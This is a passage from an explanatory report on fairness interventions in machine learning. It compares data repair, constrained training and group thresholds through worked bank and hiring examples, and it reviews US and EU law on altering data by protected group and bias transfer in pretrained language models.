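Cleaning the data after repairing it weakened the repair on both datasets, and on the census data cleaning first worked far better. These are preliminary results for a linear model with artificially added errors, but the bank's records illustrate why order matters. Reweighing gave both groups a repayment rate of 45%. If the bank then finds that 10 of group B's 30 repaid loans are duplicates and deletes them, the remaining 20 have a total weight of 30, and the unpaid loans have a total weight of 55. Group B's rate falls to 35%, 10 points below group A's, so the bank has to recalculate the weights.

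New columns can also reveal differences between groups that repairing each feature separately missed. In the earlier example, high incomes went with large savings in group A and with small savings in group B. If an analyst added a column for the ratio of savings to income, it would show middling values for everyone in group A and either very high or very low values in group B. A bank that approved only people with high ratios would approve half of group B and nobody in group A.

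A repair with a certified cap on the parity gap is safer, because the cap also covers any later step that uses only Z. The cap no longer applies if the analyst fills in missing values from another source or excludes people with incomplete records.

Differences in data preparation also make published comparisons harder to trust. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) examined nine papers that use the bank marketing dataset and found seven different combinations of basic choices, such as which version of the dataset to use and which attribute to treat as protected.

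### The new tasks that a repair has served

Repaired data work most consistently on tasks that closely resemble the proxy. A repair guided by whether income exceeded $50,000 also worked for predicting whether earnings exceeded $70,000, but these tasks differ in little more than the threshold. For less related tasks, the best results came from repairs designed to preserve the whole record, such as the modified FARE on TransFair and FRG on patients' ages. There were few such successes, and the same approach did little for two other methods on MSC2a3.

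A company with 12 teams might therefore group its tasks into, say, four families and make four repairs instead of one or 12. But the producer needs labels from every team to form the families, and with those labels it can use them directly in the repair, as the control experiment did successfully.

A later task's similarity to the proxy is only a rough guide to how well the repaired data will perform on it. The team can test this by training one model on the repaired data and another on the original records, then comparing their accuracy and parity gaps. The comparison requires the original records and people's group membership, so the producer would have to run or supervise it.

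## How much accuracy each approach gives up

A bank can make almost any model fairer by making it less accurate, so a useful comparison of the three approaches has to measure their accuracy at the same level of fairness. Cruz and Hardt ran the largest such comparison, with 11,000 models. None of them clearly beat the simple alternative of taking the most accurate model available and setting a separate threshold for each group.

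### A comparison on equal terms

Earlier comparisons often put post-processing at a disadvantage because it usually equalises the groups' error rates exactly, while other methods leave a small gap. Allowing a gap can raise accuracy substantially. The bank's model with only high and low scores was right about 77% of applicants before any correction and 71% under exact equalized odds. If the bank tolerates a gap of 5 points, it can approve 81% of group A's high scorers and none of its low scorers, leave group B's decisions unchanged, and be right 73% of the time. A rival method that reached 72% with a 5-point gap would look better than exact post-processing at 71%, but it would be less accurate than post-processing with the same gap.

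Methods also start from different models. Suppose the bank applies a fairness method to a neural network, which is then right 74% of the time with a 5-point gap. That result may be due to the fairness method, or the network may simply predict repayment better than the two-level model does. To find out, Cruz and Hardt undo the correction by choosing the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy on the fair model's scores, with no fairness requirement. They call this step unprocessing. If the network reaches 79% this way, its scores are better than the two-level model's. The bank should then set new thresholds on the same scores, allowing a 5-point gap, and see whether the result beats 74%.

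Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of a learning algorithm with a fairness method or with none, and trained each 50 times with different settings, producing 1,000 models in each of 11 scenarios. Five scenarios used US census survey data to predict income, employment, health insurance, commuting time or a change of address, with four racial groups. Five more repeated these tasks with only the two largest groups, and the last predicted how much people use medical services. In each scenario, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness, and then set its thresholds for every permitted gap in error rates. At every gap, the result matched or beat all 1,000 models, within the margin of statistical error.

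The two pre-processing methods in the study did poorly on their own. Zemel and colleagues' prototypes could achieve small gaps, but only by losing a lot of accuracy. The correlation remover, which shifts the features until they no longer have a linear correlation with group membership, also gave unimpressive trade-offs. But after Cruz and Hardt unprocessed the boosted decision trees trained on its output, those trees were the most accurate models for commuting time and employment. The margin was probably tiny, since elsewhere the study lists a different model as the most accurate for employment, with the same accuracy of 83.1%. Still, a bank can combine pre-processing and post-processing by training on altered data and then setting thresholds.

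### How far the result reaches

Cruz and Hardt judged both pre-processing methods by equalized odds, which neither was designed to achieve. Zemel and colleagues' method was designed for demographic parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, so it could achieve demographic parity perfectly and still score badly. The study did not include a repair designed for equalized odds, such as one version of LAFTR, and it did not repeat the comparison for demographic parity.

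Zemel and colleagues' method is also unrepresentative of pre-processing as a whole, because the choice of method can matter as much as the decision to repair the data. Oldfield and colleagues found that it reduced the number of positive labels in the COMPAS data from 2,795 to 161, and in the Adult data from 11,687 to 4,664. Calmon and colleagues' method left 12,330 positive labels in the Adult data and still cut the gap between men and women from 19.5 to 5.0 points. Reweighing, which changes no labels, reduced accuracy only slightly in their test on the Adult data.

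However, other work is consistent with Cruz and Hardt's. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), which proposes its own pre-processing method, says that loss of performance remains a concern even for newer methods that generate extra training records. It adds that many recent post-processing methods have reduced bias substantially without severe losses.

The number of groups affects how hard the test is. With four racial groups, the most accurate income model had a gap in error rates of 38 points. With only the two largest groups, the gap was 16 points for income and below 1 point for employment and changes of address. A study with two groups can make any method seem to give up little accuracy, because the gap to correct is small.

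All six datasets were tabular, and most were large. The medical dataset, the smallest, gave the most variable results. Cruz and Hardt suggest that scores from small datasets may be further from the true probabilities, which would make thresholds work less well.

Post-processing also had everything it needs: a known task, labels for setting the thresholds, and thresholds that could depend on each person's race. The study shows that thresholds are hard to beat when a team is correcting its own model, but it doesn't test the case of a credit bureau selling records for unknown purposes.

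### Why a repair for every task costs more

A bureau that wants every possible model to be fair has to make the whole record independent of group membership. Sohn and colleagues showed with an inequality that this is stricter than making one prediction independent of group membership.

The earlier example of incomes and savings shows how much the stricter requirement can reduce accuracy. Half of each group has a high income, and the people with large savings are the high earners in group A but the low earners in group B. Suppose that in both groups 90% of high earners repay and 10% of low earners do. A bank that approves all the high earners and no one else is right 90% of the time and approves half of each group, so it already satisfies demographic parity.

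Together, however, income and savings reveal everyone's group, so the bureau must break the link between them by scrambling one or the other. If it keeps savings and scrambles income, the lender's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, because half of people repay whether their savings are large or small. If it keeps income instead, a department that needed to know about savings loses accuracy in the same way. Both could have trained fair and accurate models on the original records, but no single repair allows both to do so.

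### One task, many models

A producer who knows the task can avoid that choice. Sohn and colleagues train one neural network to alter the records and another to predict the task's label from them. The first network changes the records to minimise

prediction error + λ × ρ(predictions, protected attribute),

where ρ is the strength of dependence, which a third network estimates, and λ sets the weight on fairness. The producer also limits how far each feature, and if necessary the label, may move. The predicting network trains in the ordinary way, with no fairness penalty, so it becomes fairer only because of the changes to its data. The hope is that the same will happen to a model that somebody else trains.

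Sohn and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much fairer that other model will be. Measuring each improvement as a fall in ρ, the limit is

user's improvement ≥ producer's improvement − D − √(2 − 2r) − C/λ.

Here D is how much more unfair the producer's model was than the user's before the repair, and r is the correlation between the two models' predictions on the repaired data. C grows with how much the repair may change the data and with the difference in performance between the two models on the original data.

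The square-root term means that the guarantee is useful only when the two models agree very closely. Even when their agreement, r, is 0.98, the term equals √0.04, or 0.2. If a repair reduces ρ for the producer's model from 0.30 to 0.05, an improvement of 0.25, and the user's model started out equally unfair, the guaranteed improvement for the user's model is at most 0.05, before subtracting C/λ. If r is 0.95, no improvement is guaranteed.

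Three further conditions apply. The producer's network must be flexible enough to imitate any model the user might train. Small changes in a record must produce only small changes in a prediction, which rules out decision trees. New applicants' records must also go through the same repair, so the producer needs to know each applicant's group.

The experiments were more encouraging than the guarantee. Sohn and colleagues trained five kinds of model on three repaired census datasets, and their method generally gave slightly better trade-offs than four other pre-processing methods, including reweighing. Boosted trees, which break the smoothness condition, tended to make the results less consistent from model to model. For one task, predicting who has public health insurance with disability as the protected attribute, the study gives AUC at three levels of repair:

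| | No repair | Small changes allowed | Medium changes allowed | Large changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.674 | 0.658 |
| Random forest | 0.727 | 0.731 | 0.706 | 0.678 |

The mildest repair barely lowered accuracy. The strongest lowered it by 0.067 for the neural network and 0.049 for the random forest, although both trained on the same repaired data.

The best evidence that such a repair can carry over to another model comes from photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair equally well in men and women. Sohn and colleagues used one network to help alter the photographs, then trained a smaller network on the result. The smaller network's unfairness, measured by a score that is zero under equalized odds, fell by about two thirds, from 0.342 to 0.113, while its AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.973. They also tried an earlier method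 that alters photographs to suit an already trained network, which made that network fairer but did not consistently improve the smaller one.

The repair changes what the task depends on by lightening the men's hair and darkening the women's in the photographs. A model for another task, such as recognising glasses, might lose little accuracy from this, but it would also gain no protection.

In-processing had slightly better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than pre-processing. A data producer who accepts that loss and uses pre-processing gets data that work with several learning algorithms, but only for one task.

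### Repairs that lose nothing

In theory, pre-processing need not lose any accuracy compared with the best fair model. Ferrara observes that pre-processing methods often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy they will lose, but *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) provides one by constructing repaired data for which the loss relative to the best fair model is zero.

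Their repair sorts the people in each group by their probability of repayment and then cuts both lists at the same percentiles. It makes a cut wherever the probability changes in either group. In the income example from the discussion of reweighing, high earners make up 64% of group A and 32% of group B, so the cuts come at 32% and 64%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, top 32% | 32 high earners, 24 repaid | 32 high earners, 24 repaid |
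| Cell 2, next 32% | 32 high earners, 24 repaid | 32 low earners, about 3 repaid |
| Cell 3, last 36% | 36 low earners, 12 repaid | 36 low earners, about 3 repaid |

A random draw splits group A's high earners between cells 1 and 2, and the bank sees only each applicant's cell. Each cell contains equal fractions of the two groups, so any rule based on the cell satisfies demographic parity. The most accurate rule is to approve only cell 1, which is correct for about 71% of applicants. The best fair rule on the original records, which the reductions method found, is equally accurate.

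The cells don't depend on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted, so a cautious lender and a bold one could use the same ones. Agarwal and Deshpande also construct lossless repairs for equal opportunity and for equal false positive rates, though not for both at once.

The proof assumes that the producer knows the exact probability of repayment for every kind of person. In practice it would have to estimate these probabilities from a sample, and Agarwal and Deshpande report no experiments. The producer also needs to know every applicant's group, and the task must have a yes-or-no label. A savings department that received the cells would still get demographic parity, because any use of the cells satisfies it. But the department would know only where each person ranks as a borrower, and the guarantee of no lost accuracy would not apply to its task.

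Zeng and colleagues proved that all three approaches can reach the most accurate fair classifier, but their theorem also applies only to one known task. Neither result conflicts with the income and savings example, where the loss came from using one repair for two tasks.

Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021) prove in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* that pre-processing can beat post-processing, but they use "pre-processing" in a different sense. Their pre-processor rewrites each new applicant's record before passing it to a model that has already been trained. If the model is certain to approve one record and certain to refuse another, the pre-processor can produce any decision by submitting one or the other, so it can imitate every post-processor. They show that without two such records, it cannot imitate every post-processor.

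The pre-processor can do better than imitate the post-processor because it has access to the applicant's features, while the post-processor in this comparison has access only to the model's yes or no and the applicant's group. In the earlier bank example, the model ignored an informative credit check and approved all of group A and none of group B, so adjusting its decisions could achieve equalized odds only at 50% accuracy. If the model identified the groups by their addresses, a pre-processor could submit a group A address for everyone who passed the credit check and a group B address for everyone who failed. The bank would then achieve equalized odds at 90% accuracy.

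Khodadadian and colleagues give two conditions under which some pre-processor makes fewer mistakes than any post-processor and discriminates less than the most accurate post-processor. First, correct approvals and correct refusals must each outnumber both kinds of mistake in each group. Second, a particular kind of applicant must exist, such as one in the disadvantaged group who is probably qualified but whom the model doesn't already rate highest.

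The advantage comes from more information, which a post-processor can also have. The theorem doesn't cover thresholds on detailed scores or add-on models that use the applicant's features, such as Ţifrea and colleagues' model. It also gives a data producer little support, because nobody trains a new model on the rewritten records.

### Accuracy on biased labels

Accuracy measurements compare predictions with recorded labels. If those labels reflect prejudice, a fairness correction can lower measured accuracy while making the predictions more accurate.

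Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group can do the job. Past managers judged group A correctly but recorded 60% of the able people in group B as unsuitable, whatever their test results:

| | Able to do the job | Recorded as able |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, passed the test | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Group A, failed the test | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Group B, passed the test | 45 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
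| Group B, failed the test | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The rule that best matches the records is to hire the people in group A who passed and nobody in group B. It agrees with 85% of the records but is right about only 70% of the people. Hiring everyone who passed agrees with 78% of the records and is right about 90% of the people. This fairer rule is therefore 7 points less accurate when measured against the records, but 20 points more accurate about the people themselves.

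A fairness constraint can lead the employer to the better rule even though it relies on the same biased records. Among people recorded as able, 45 of 50 in group A and 18 of 20 in group B passed the test, which is 90% in both groups. Hiring everyone who passed therefore satisfies equal opportunity on the records, and no other rule that satisfies it matches more of the records. Blum and Stangl proved in 2019 that fairness constraints can in this way recover the true best classifier from biased data.

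Reweighing would also work here. Among the people in group B who passed, it gives the 18 positive records a total weight of 31.5 and the 32 negative ones 26, so ordinary training would approve these people. Biased labels don't necessarily favour one stage of correction over another, but they can make every stage appear to lose more accuracy than it does.

The recovery depends on the kind of bias. If the managers had wrongly rejected 30 of the able people in group B who passed and none of those who failed, the records would show 15 of 20 able people passing, or 75%. Hiring everyone who passed would then violate equal opportunity on the records, so an exact constraint would rule out the best policy. The records might instead be correct, in which case the 7-point loss would be real. The employer can't tell from the records alone which case applies.

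This is less of a problem for Cruz and Hardt's results than it would be for a study of hiring or policing, because commuting times and changes of address don't depend on a manager's opinion. Cruz and Hardt also left out the COMPAS data, partly because of measurement bias. They mention research in which fairness constraints improved accuracy on noisy labels by helping the model learn about small subgroups.

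Changing the labels can also make a repair seem to lose less accuracy than it does. When Sohn and colleagues allowed their method to alter labels in the public insurance data, the neural network's AUC under the mildest repair rose from 0.715 to 0.804, higher than the 0.725 it achieved without any repair. But the 0.804 measures how well the network predicted the altered labels. They acknowledge that training on altered labels makes a model worse at predicting the real ones.

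### What a lost point of accuracy is worth

Even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the savings from a single repair if a model makes enough decisions. Let N be the number of decisions a model makes over its lifetime, m the average cost of a mistake, and a the accuracy it loses compared with a model that its own team corrected. The loss from using repaired data is then

ℓ = a × N × m.

Suppose a is one percentage point and a mistake costs $200. Using repaired data then loses an average of $2 per decision. Correcting and auditing a model separately cost $10,000 in the earlier comparison, which equals the loss over 5,000 decisions. The loss is $1,000 for a model that makes 500 decisions and $100,000 for one that makes 50,000.

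Take a company with 30 small models of the first kind and six large ones of the second. Separate corrections for all 36 would cost $360,000. A single repair costs $120,000, but if every team used it, the lost accuracy would add $630,000. The cheapest policy is mixed, with repaired data for the small models and separate corrections for the large ones. It costs $210,000 in total:

- $120,000 for the repair
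- $30,000 for the small models' lost accuracy
- $60,000 for correcting the six large models

These figures assume the same one-point loss everywhere. The TransFair results suggest that the loss will be larger for tasks unlike the one that guided the repair, so a team with such a task may need its own correction even for a small model. The correction may also cost less than $10,000. Once a model has scored the data, finding the thresholds usually takes a few seconds of computing, according to Cruz and Hardt, so most of the cost is staff time and auditing. The mixed policy also requires some teams to keep using the original records, so the company can no longer rely on the repair to protect it from a careless team.

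## Who can intervene, and who may use group membership

A company can choose the cheapest correction for each model only if it controls its data, training code and thresholds, and knows people's group membership. Many organisations lack at least one of these. In the table, "every decision" means someone must know the group of each new applicant.

| Intervention | What the organisation must control | When it uses group membership |
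|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, sampling or relabelling | Training data | Repair |
| Quantile repair | Training data and each new applicant's record | Repair and every decision |
| Random rewriting of records within limits | Training data and each new applicant's record | Repair and every decision |
| Encoder that takes only the features | Training data and each new applicant's record | Repair |
| Constraint or penalty in training | Training code | Training |
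| Group thresholds | Scores | Setting the thresholds and every decision |
| Add-on model that corrects scores | Scores and features | Training the add-on |

The row on training has two exceptions. The reductions method can work without changing the algorithm's code, and a constrained model that takes group membership as an input uses it for every decision.

Calmon and colleagues proposed the random rewriting in the table. They accept that a model which uses the protected attribute "may qualify as disparate treatment", and they offer a variant that hides the attribute from the model, but the step that rewrites each applicant's record still uses it. In one version, the bank keeps a model trained on the original data and makes the correction only by rewriting new applicants' records according to their group. Two people with identical records can then have different chances of a loan because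 they belong to different groups.

### Preparing and deciding under American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) explains that the simplest way for a model builder to avoid disparate treatment is never to ask about race or sex, but that nobody can check for disparate impact without this information.

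If a bank reweighs its past loans by race and trains a model that doesn't take race as an input, two applicants with the same features get the same score regardless of race. If the bank instead sets the minimum chance of repayment at 75% for group A and 25% for group B, an applicant with a 50% chance gets a loan only if they belong to group B. Using separate thresholds is plainly disparate treatment, while the legal status of reweighing is unsettled.

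In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This banned a practice the US Employment Service used in the 1980s, when it reported job seekers' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group. Quantile repair of a test score by race is nearly the same calculation, so it would probably be unlawful even if it were called pre-processing. The Act doesn't mention weighting past records. It is an open question whether a model's rating of a résumé is a "test", and whether reweighing the model's training data alters the results.

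Lenders often don't have data on applicants' group membership. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, generally stops lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But mortgage lenders must collect some of this information for monitoring, and lenders may collect it to test their own compliance. A credit card company that wants to reweigh its records by race will usually have to estimate race, for instance from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates will carry over into the weights.

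### The retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has put less pressure on companies to look for such gaps. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which it writes, and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its official page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The same rule stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which had been a lawful way to consider group membership in lending. In May 2026 the CFPB cut the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, dropping the reasons for denials and the detailed racial categories.

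The April rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the statute, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, written for consumer lawyers, mentions a suit in the District of Columbia to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on October 29.

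Disparate-impact liability still exists under other laws. The 1991 Act that banned adjusted test scores also wrote it into employment law, so workers can still sue when agencies do not. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that many mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act and that state laws are unchanged. The CFPB's rule therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

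States have moved in different directions. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

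### Is altering data by group disparate treatment?

Lawyers who think so have made related arguments against both states. xAI, which develops the Grok model, sued Colorado over its original law in April 2026, and the federal government joined the case. The Justice Department (2026) argues that forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparities violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Its complaint says companies would have to use race, sex and religion "when building and using" their models, as quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, so the objection covers data preparation as well as decisions.

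The Mortgage Bankers Association sued New Jersey in September over its new disparate-impact rule. The association argues that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability under the rule is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). But it describes the federal ban as one on considering race in a credit decision, so it is debatable whether the ban covers a model that learned from reweighted records but never receives an applicant's race.

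Lawyers on the other side can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighters' case. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer but added that employment law does not stop an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The law professor Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that building a model involves many choices, and that a designer can take race into account in some of them without discriminating against anyone. The lawyers behind the Massachusetts suit, from the Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center, are defending disparate-impact liability rather than any method of repair, but a lender can hardly comply with a ban on unjustified effects unless it may measure results by group and change its model when it finds a problem.

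The two state cases may not settle the question. Both concern what a state may require, whereas a private bank that voluntarily repairs its data must comply with statutes such as ECOA. In the Colorado case, the court suspended the deadlines in April and barred enforcement until it rules on a motion that xAI had not filed as of mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

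Reweighing is easier to defend legally than quantile repair, which changes an applicant's score because of that applicant's group. Under reweighing, an applicant's own race plays no part in the decision about them, but the company still chose the weights by race, and some applicants will lose loans they would have received under the original weights.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

Under European data protection law, the first question is whether an organisation may process the attribute at all. The law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A bank therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to repair its data for sex, but it needs a specific permission to do so for ethnicity.

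Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act gave that permission to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring systems, so that they could detect and correct bias. A provider is an organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the European Commission had wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but lawmakers kept the stricter wording.

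An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- It limits re-use of the sensitive data and protects them with current security and privacy measures.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
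- It records why it needed the data.

The permission already applies, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the main duties for high-risk systems now start in 2027 and 2028. Article 4a does not require anyone except providers of high-risk systems to look for bias.

These conditions are easier to meet when a correction needs ethnicity only for a limited time. A bank can use ethnicity to reweigh its records or constrain its training, and then delete the ethnicity data. Group thresholds and quantile repair need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the model is in use. That is hard to reconcile with the deletion rule, and also with strict necessity if another method would work without the information.

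Article 4a also deals only with processing the data, so the resulting decision can still be unlawful under discrimination law. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported the difference.

### A bank, a statistics office and a hospital

A bank that buys credit scores from a vendor and cannot see inside the vendor's model can only adjust the scores it receives or alter the records it submits. Thresholds that differ by race would be disparate treatment in the United States, so the bank can only move the threshold for everyone or train an add-on model that takes only the applicants' features as input. Training the add-on uses past applicants' group membership, so it raises the same unsettled question as reweighing.

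In the EU, this bank gains most from the 2026 amendment, because it is a deployer and Article 10(5) covered only providers. But if the add-on counts as a substantial modification of a high-risk system, the bank becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the vendor must then give the bank technical documentation and access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes.

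A statistics office that publishes data can only pre-process, since it doesn't control how others train models or make decisions. It usually knows which group each person belongs to, but it has fewer repair methods to choose from than the table suggests. New records need the same repair, and many users won't know group membership, so the office would have to publish an encoder that works without it. Publishing weights for the records avoids this problem, but each set of weights works for only one label.

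The office also has a reason not to repair its main dataset. People use official statistics to measure inequality, and a file that hides the income gap between two groups is useless for that. If the office publishes both versions, a careless user can train a model on the original. A better arrangement is to publish the repaired file and let approved researchers use the original under supervision.

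The office's legal position is also awkward. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection would bind it directly as a government body, so altering records by race could expose it to a challenge that a private company would not face. In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act covers providers and deployers. An office that only publishes a table does not obviously fit either definition in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It might count as a provider if the encoder is an AI system. Otherwise it would have to rely on the separate rules for statistical work.

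A hospital that trains its own model to predict which patients will need intensive care can intervene at all three stages. It has the records, the code, the scores and one known task, so it has little need for a data repair designed for unknown uses. If the model is less accurate for a minority, the hospital can look for better features or constrain the training, and it can compare error rates afterwards because it learns what happened to its patients. In the EU it is a provider, since it puts the system into service for its own use. A constraint that uses ethnicity only during training fits Article 4a better than thresholds that depend on each patient's ethnicity. The deletion rule complicates later checks because the hospital will need ethnicity data again when it retrains the model, either collected afresh or held lawfully for another purpose such as treatment.

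### Responsibility after the data change hands

The hospital sees both the causes and the consequences of its model's mistakes, but when a credit bureau repairs data for a bank, there may be no one who sees both. The repair protects applicants even if the bank's analyst has never thought about fairness, but the analyst may take the bureau's certificate as proof of fairness and check nothing further.

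That would be a mistake even if the certificate were correct, because groups with equal approval rates can still have very different error rates. To detect such a difference, someone must combine repayment outcomes, which the bank has, with group membership, which the bureau has. If the attribute is ethnicity and the bureau relies on Article 4a, the bureau is not allowed to pass that data on.

Under ECOA, the lender remains responsible for its own lending decisions even when a bureau does the pre-processing. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with tools, services, components or processes to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A bureau that converts each new applicant's record is supplying a service, but one that sells a finished data file may fall outside the rule because the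 list does not mention data.

Whatever the law requires, the bureau should tell the bank which fairness standard the repair meets, for which population, and that the limit no longer holds if the bank adds other columns. The contract should also name the party that will check error rates. Otherwise, the bank may assume that the bureau has checked them, which the bureau cannot do without outcome data.

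### Computing with encrypted attributes

Cryptography can help two parties make such a check without showing each other their data. Kilbertus and colleagues propose that each person split their protected attribute into two random-looking numbers and give one to the company and the other to a regulator. Suppose the attribute is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A member picks a random digit, say 7, and sends it to the regulator. The member then computes 1 − 7 = −6, adds 10 to get a digit from 0 to 9, and sends the result, 4, to the company. Neither number reveals the attribute alone, but they add up to 11, and the last digit of that sum is the attribute, 1.

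The parties can also add up shares without decoding anyone's attribute. Suppose the company has approved three people:

| | Attribute | Regulator's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Second person | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Third person | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum, last digit only | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Adding the two sums gives 4 + 8 = 12, which leaves 2, so two of the three people belong to the group. The real protocol uses numbers up to 2⁶⁴ and more elaborate steps that also keep the company's model secret from the regulator.

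Kilbertus and colleagues use this technique to let the regulator certify that a model is fair, the company train a model under a fairness constraint, and an applicant challenge a decision. To support challenges, the regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of the certified model. If the company secretly switches to another model, a challenge will expose the switch whenever the two models would have decided the applicant's case differently.

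The method requires a regulator that won't collude with the company, and its privacy proof assumes that both follow the protocol. Encryption also makes calculations slower and less flexible. In 2018, multiplying two ordinary decimal numbers under encryption took more than 15 milliseconds, so Kilbertus and colleagues used a simpler number format and adapted a protocol for logistic regression. Their fairness constraint compares approval rates. They left error rates, which a bank with repaired data would most need to check, to future work.

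Encryption also leaves part of the access problem unsolved. People must still be willing to supply the attribute, and a repair that depends on each new applicant's group would need a new encrypted calculation for each one. The legal dispute remains too, because the Justice Department objects to race shaping the model, and it still does when a company trains on encrypted race data without learning anyone's race. In the EU, it is unclear whether giving another party an unreadable share of the data counts as transmitting it.

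## Does cleaning the data first work for pretrained models?

A company that adapts someone else's pretrained model can repair its own records, but not the text or pictures from which the model first learned. Developers train a pretrained model on a large general dataset, often from the web, so that other people can use it for their own tasks. Users may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, or prompt it by giving it instructions and perhaps a few examples, which leaves the model unchanged. Luo and colleagues count the language models BERT and GPT-4 among the representations that many later classifiers build on, and they say that whoever produces the representation is responsible for fairness.

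The argument for repairing data first looks strongest here, because one body of data feeds a model that may serve thousands of tasks its developer never considered. In the earlier cost comparison, a repair saved $6,000 per model after allowing for lost accuracy. At that rate, a developer who spent $30 million on cleaning would need more than 5,000 later models to justify it. A popular pretrained model could well have that many. Cleaning the data before training also avoids having to train again. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, put one training run at over 500 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), even for a fairly simple model like BERT.

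A pretrained model has two datasets to clean, the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, and cleaning either one is pre-processing. Cleaning the pretraining data might help every later task, while cleaning a fine-tuning dataset helps only one. But cleaning the pretraining data saves work only if the later models no longer need their own corrections. Which dataset matters more depends on how much bias from pretraining remains after fine-tuning.

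### Early tests of bias transfer

The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining make it behave unfairly in later tasks. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa for two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies without pronouns. The other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention groups such as gay people.

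Before fine-tuning, researchers altered the pretrained model by adding random noise or by subtracting the part of its word representations most closely linked to gender. Neither change made much difference to the gender disparities when the model classified biographies by occupation. However much gender information they subtracted, the model recognised surgeons whose biographies used "he" 1.3 times as often as those whose biographies used "she". Even a version with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of disparities across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), so the biographies alone were enough to produce it.

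But cleaning the fine-tuning data didn't work either. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the pretrained model's disparities hardly changed. In the toxicity task, they removed comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms. The table shows how closely the resulting pattern of false alarms across the terms matched that of the ordinary fine-tuned model:

| | Original comments | No comments with identity terms |
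|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the comparison model) | 0.93 |
| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either source of bias could reproduce much of the pattern, which disappeared only when both were gone. This suggests that cleaning both datasets would help, but the evidence is indirect because Steed and colleagues never cleaned the pretraining text. They instead skipped pretraining, which cut accuracy from 94% to 67%. The correlations also show only whether the same terms trigger false alarms, not how many false alarms occur.

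Earlier results on correcting the model first were more encouraging. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a language model with a fairness objective, then fine-tuning it again on a new task without one. Some of the benefit remained after the second fine-tuning. However, this method changed the training objective, not the pretraining data.

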